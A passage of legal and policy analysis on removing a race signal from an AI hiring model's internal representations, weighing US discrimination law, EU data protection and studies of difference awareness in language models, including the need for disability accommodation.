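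Legally, the edit is partly race-conscious and partly race-blind. The developer needs data labelled by race to find the direction, and the program measures how strongly each CV suggests a race before cancelling that signal. But it applies the same rule to everyone and leaves all applicants at the same position along that direction. Orchestras that laid carpet to muffle musicians' shoes also had to think about sex to keep it from influencing the judges.

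The edit also differs from a fairness constraint in its purpose. A penalty on the gap in selection rates pushes the model towards a particular result for each group, whereas the edit stops the model from reacting to race, whatever the selection rates are. Even someone who accepts the Office of Legal Counsel's view of racial purposes should find the edit easier to defend than the penalty, because its aim is equal treatment of individuals. If the unedited model favoured Black applicants, fewer of them would get interviews after the edit, but they would lose only an advantage that Title VII did not allow the employer to give them.

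If an employer edits the model after scoring the applicants, those who lose interviews as a result could still cite *Ricci*. Paired tests on the same CVs could give the employer the strong evidence that *Ricci* requires, although that case concerned the fear of a disparate impact claim, not a disparate treatment claim.

The researchers found the direction using invented people, which fits Article 4a's preference for artificial data. But the program calculates a number for every real applicant that tends to reflect perceived ethnicity. Under EU data protection law, a regulator could regard that as processing sensitive data, even if the program discards the number immediately. However, the unedited model already produces the same activations whenever it reads a CV, so the edit arguably reveals nothing new about anyone.

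An edited model could still have a disparate impact, because the edit does not remove differences in schooling and experience.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

A model that has learned to disregard group differences can also make mistakes where those differences matter. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 16,000 questions across eight scenarios. Some questions are factual, such as who is subject to compulsory military service in the United States, which applies only to men. Others ask for a value judgement, such as whether calling a Muslim a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one. Recognising such differences was a separate ability from avoiding bias, and existing methods of reducing bias sometimes made models worse at recognising them.

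A follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), argues that models may recognise the differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Ten models did better on four tests when they first identified any relevant difference and then decided what followed from it.

The law sometimes requires employers to take a protected characteristic into account. The Americans with Disabilities Act and the EU employment directive, for example, both require reasonable accommodation for disabled people. If an applicant explains that she missed a timed online test because it did not work with her screen reader, a model trained to treat everyone identically might reject her with everyone else who missed it, but the employer would have to offer her an accessible test. A principle that hiring models should ignore protected attributes therefore needs an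 exception for accommodation.
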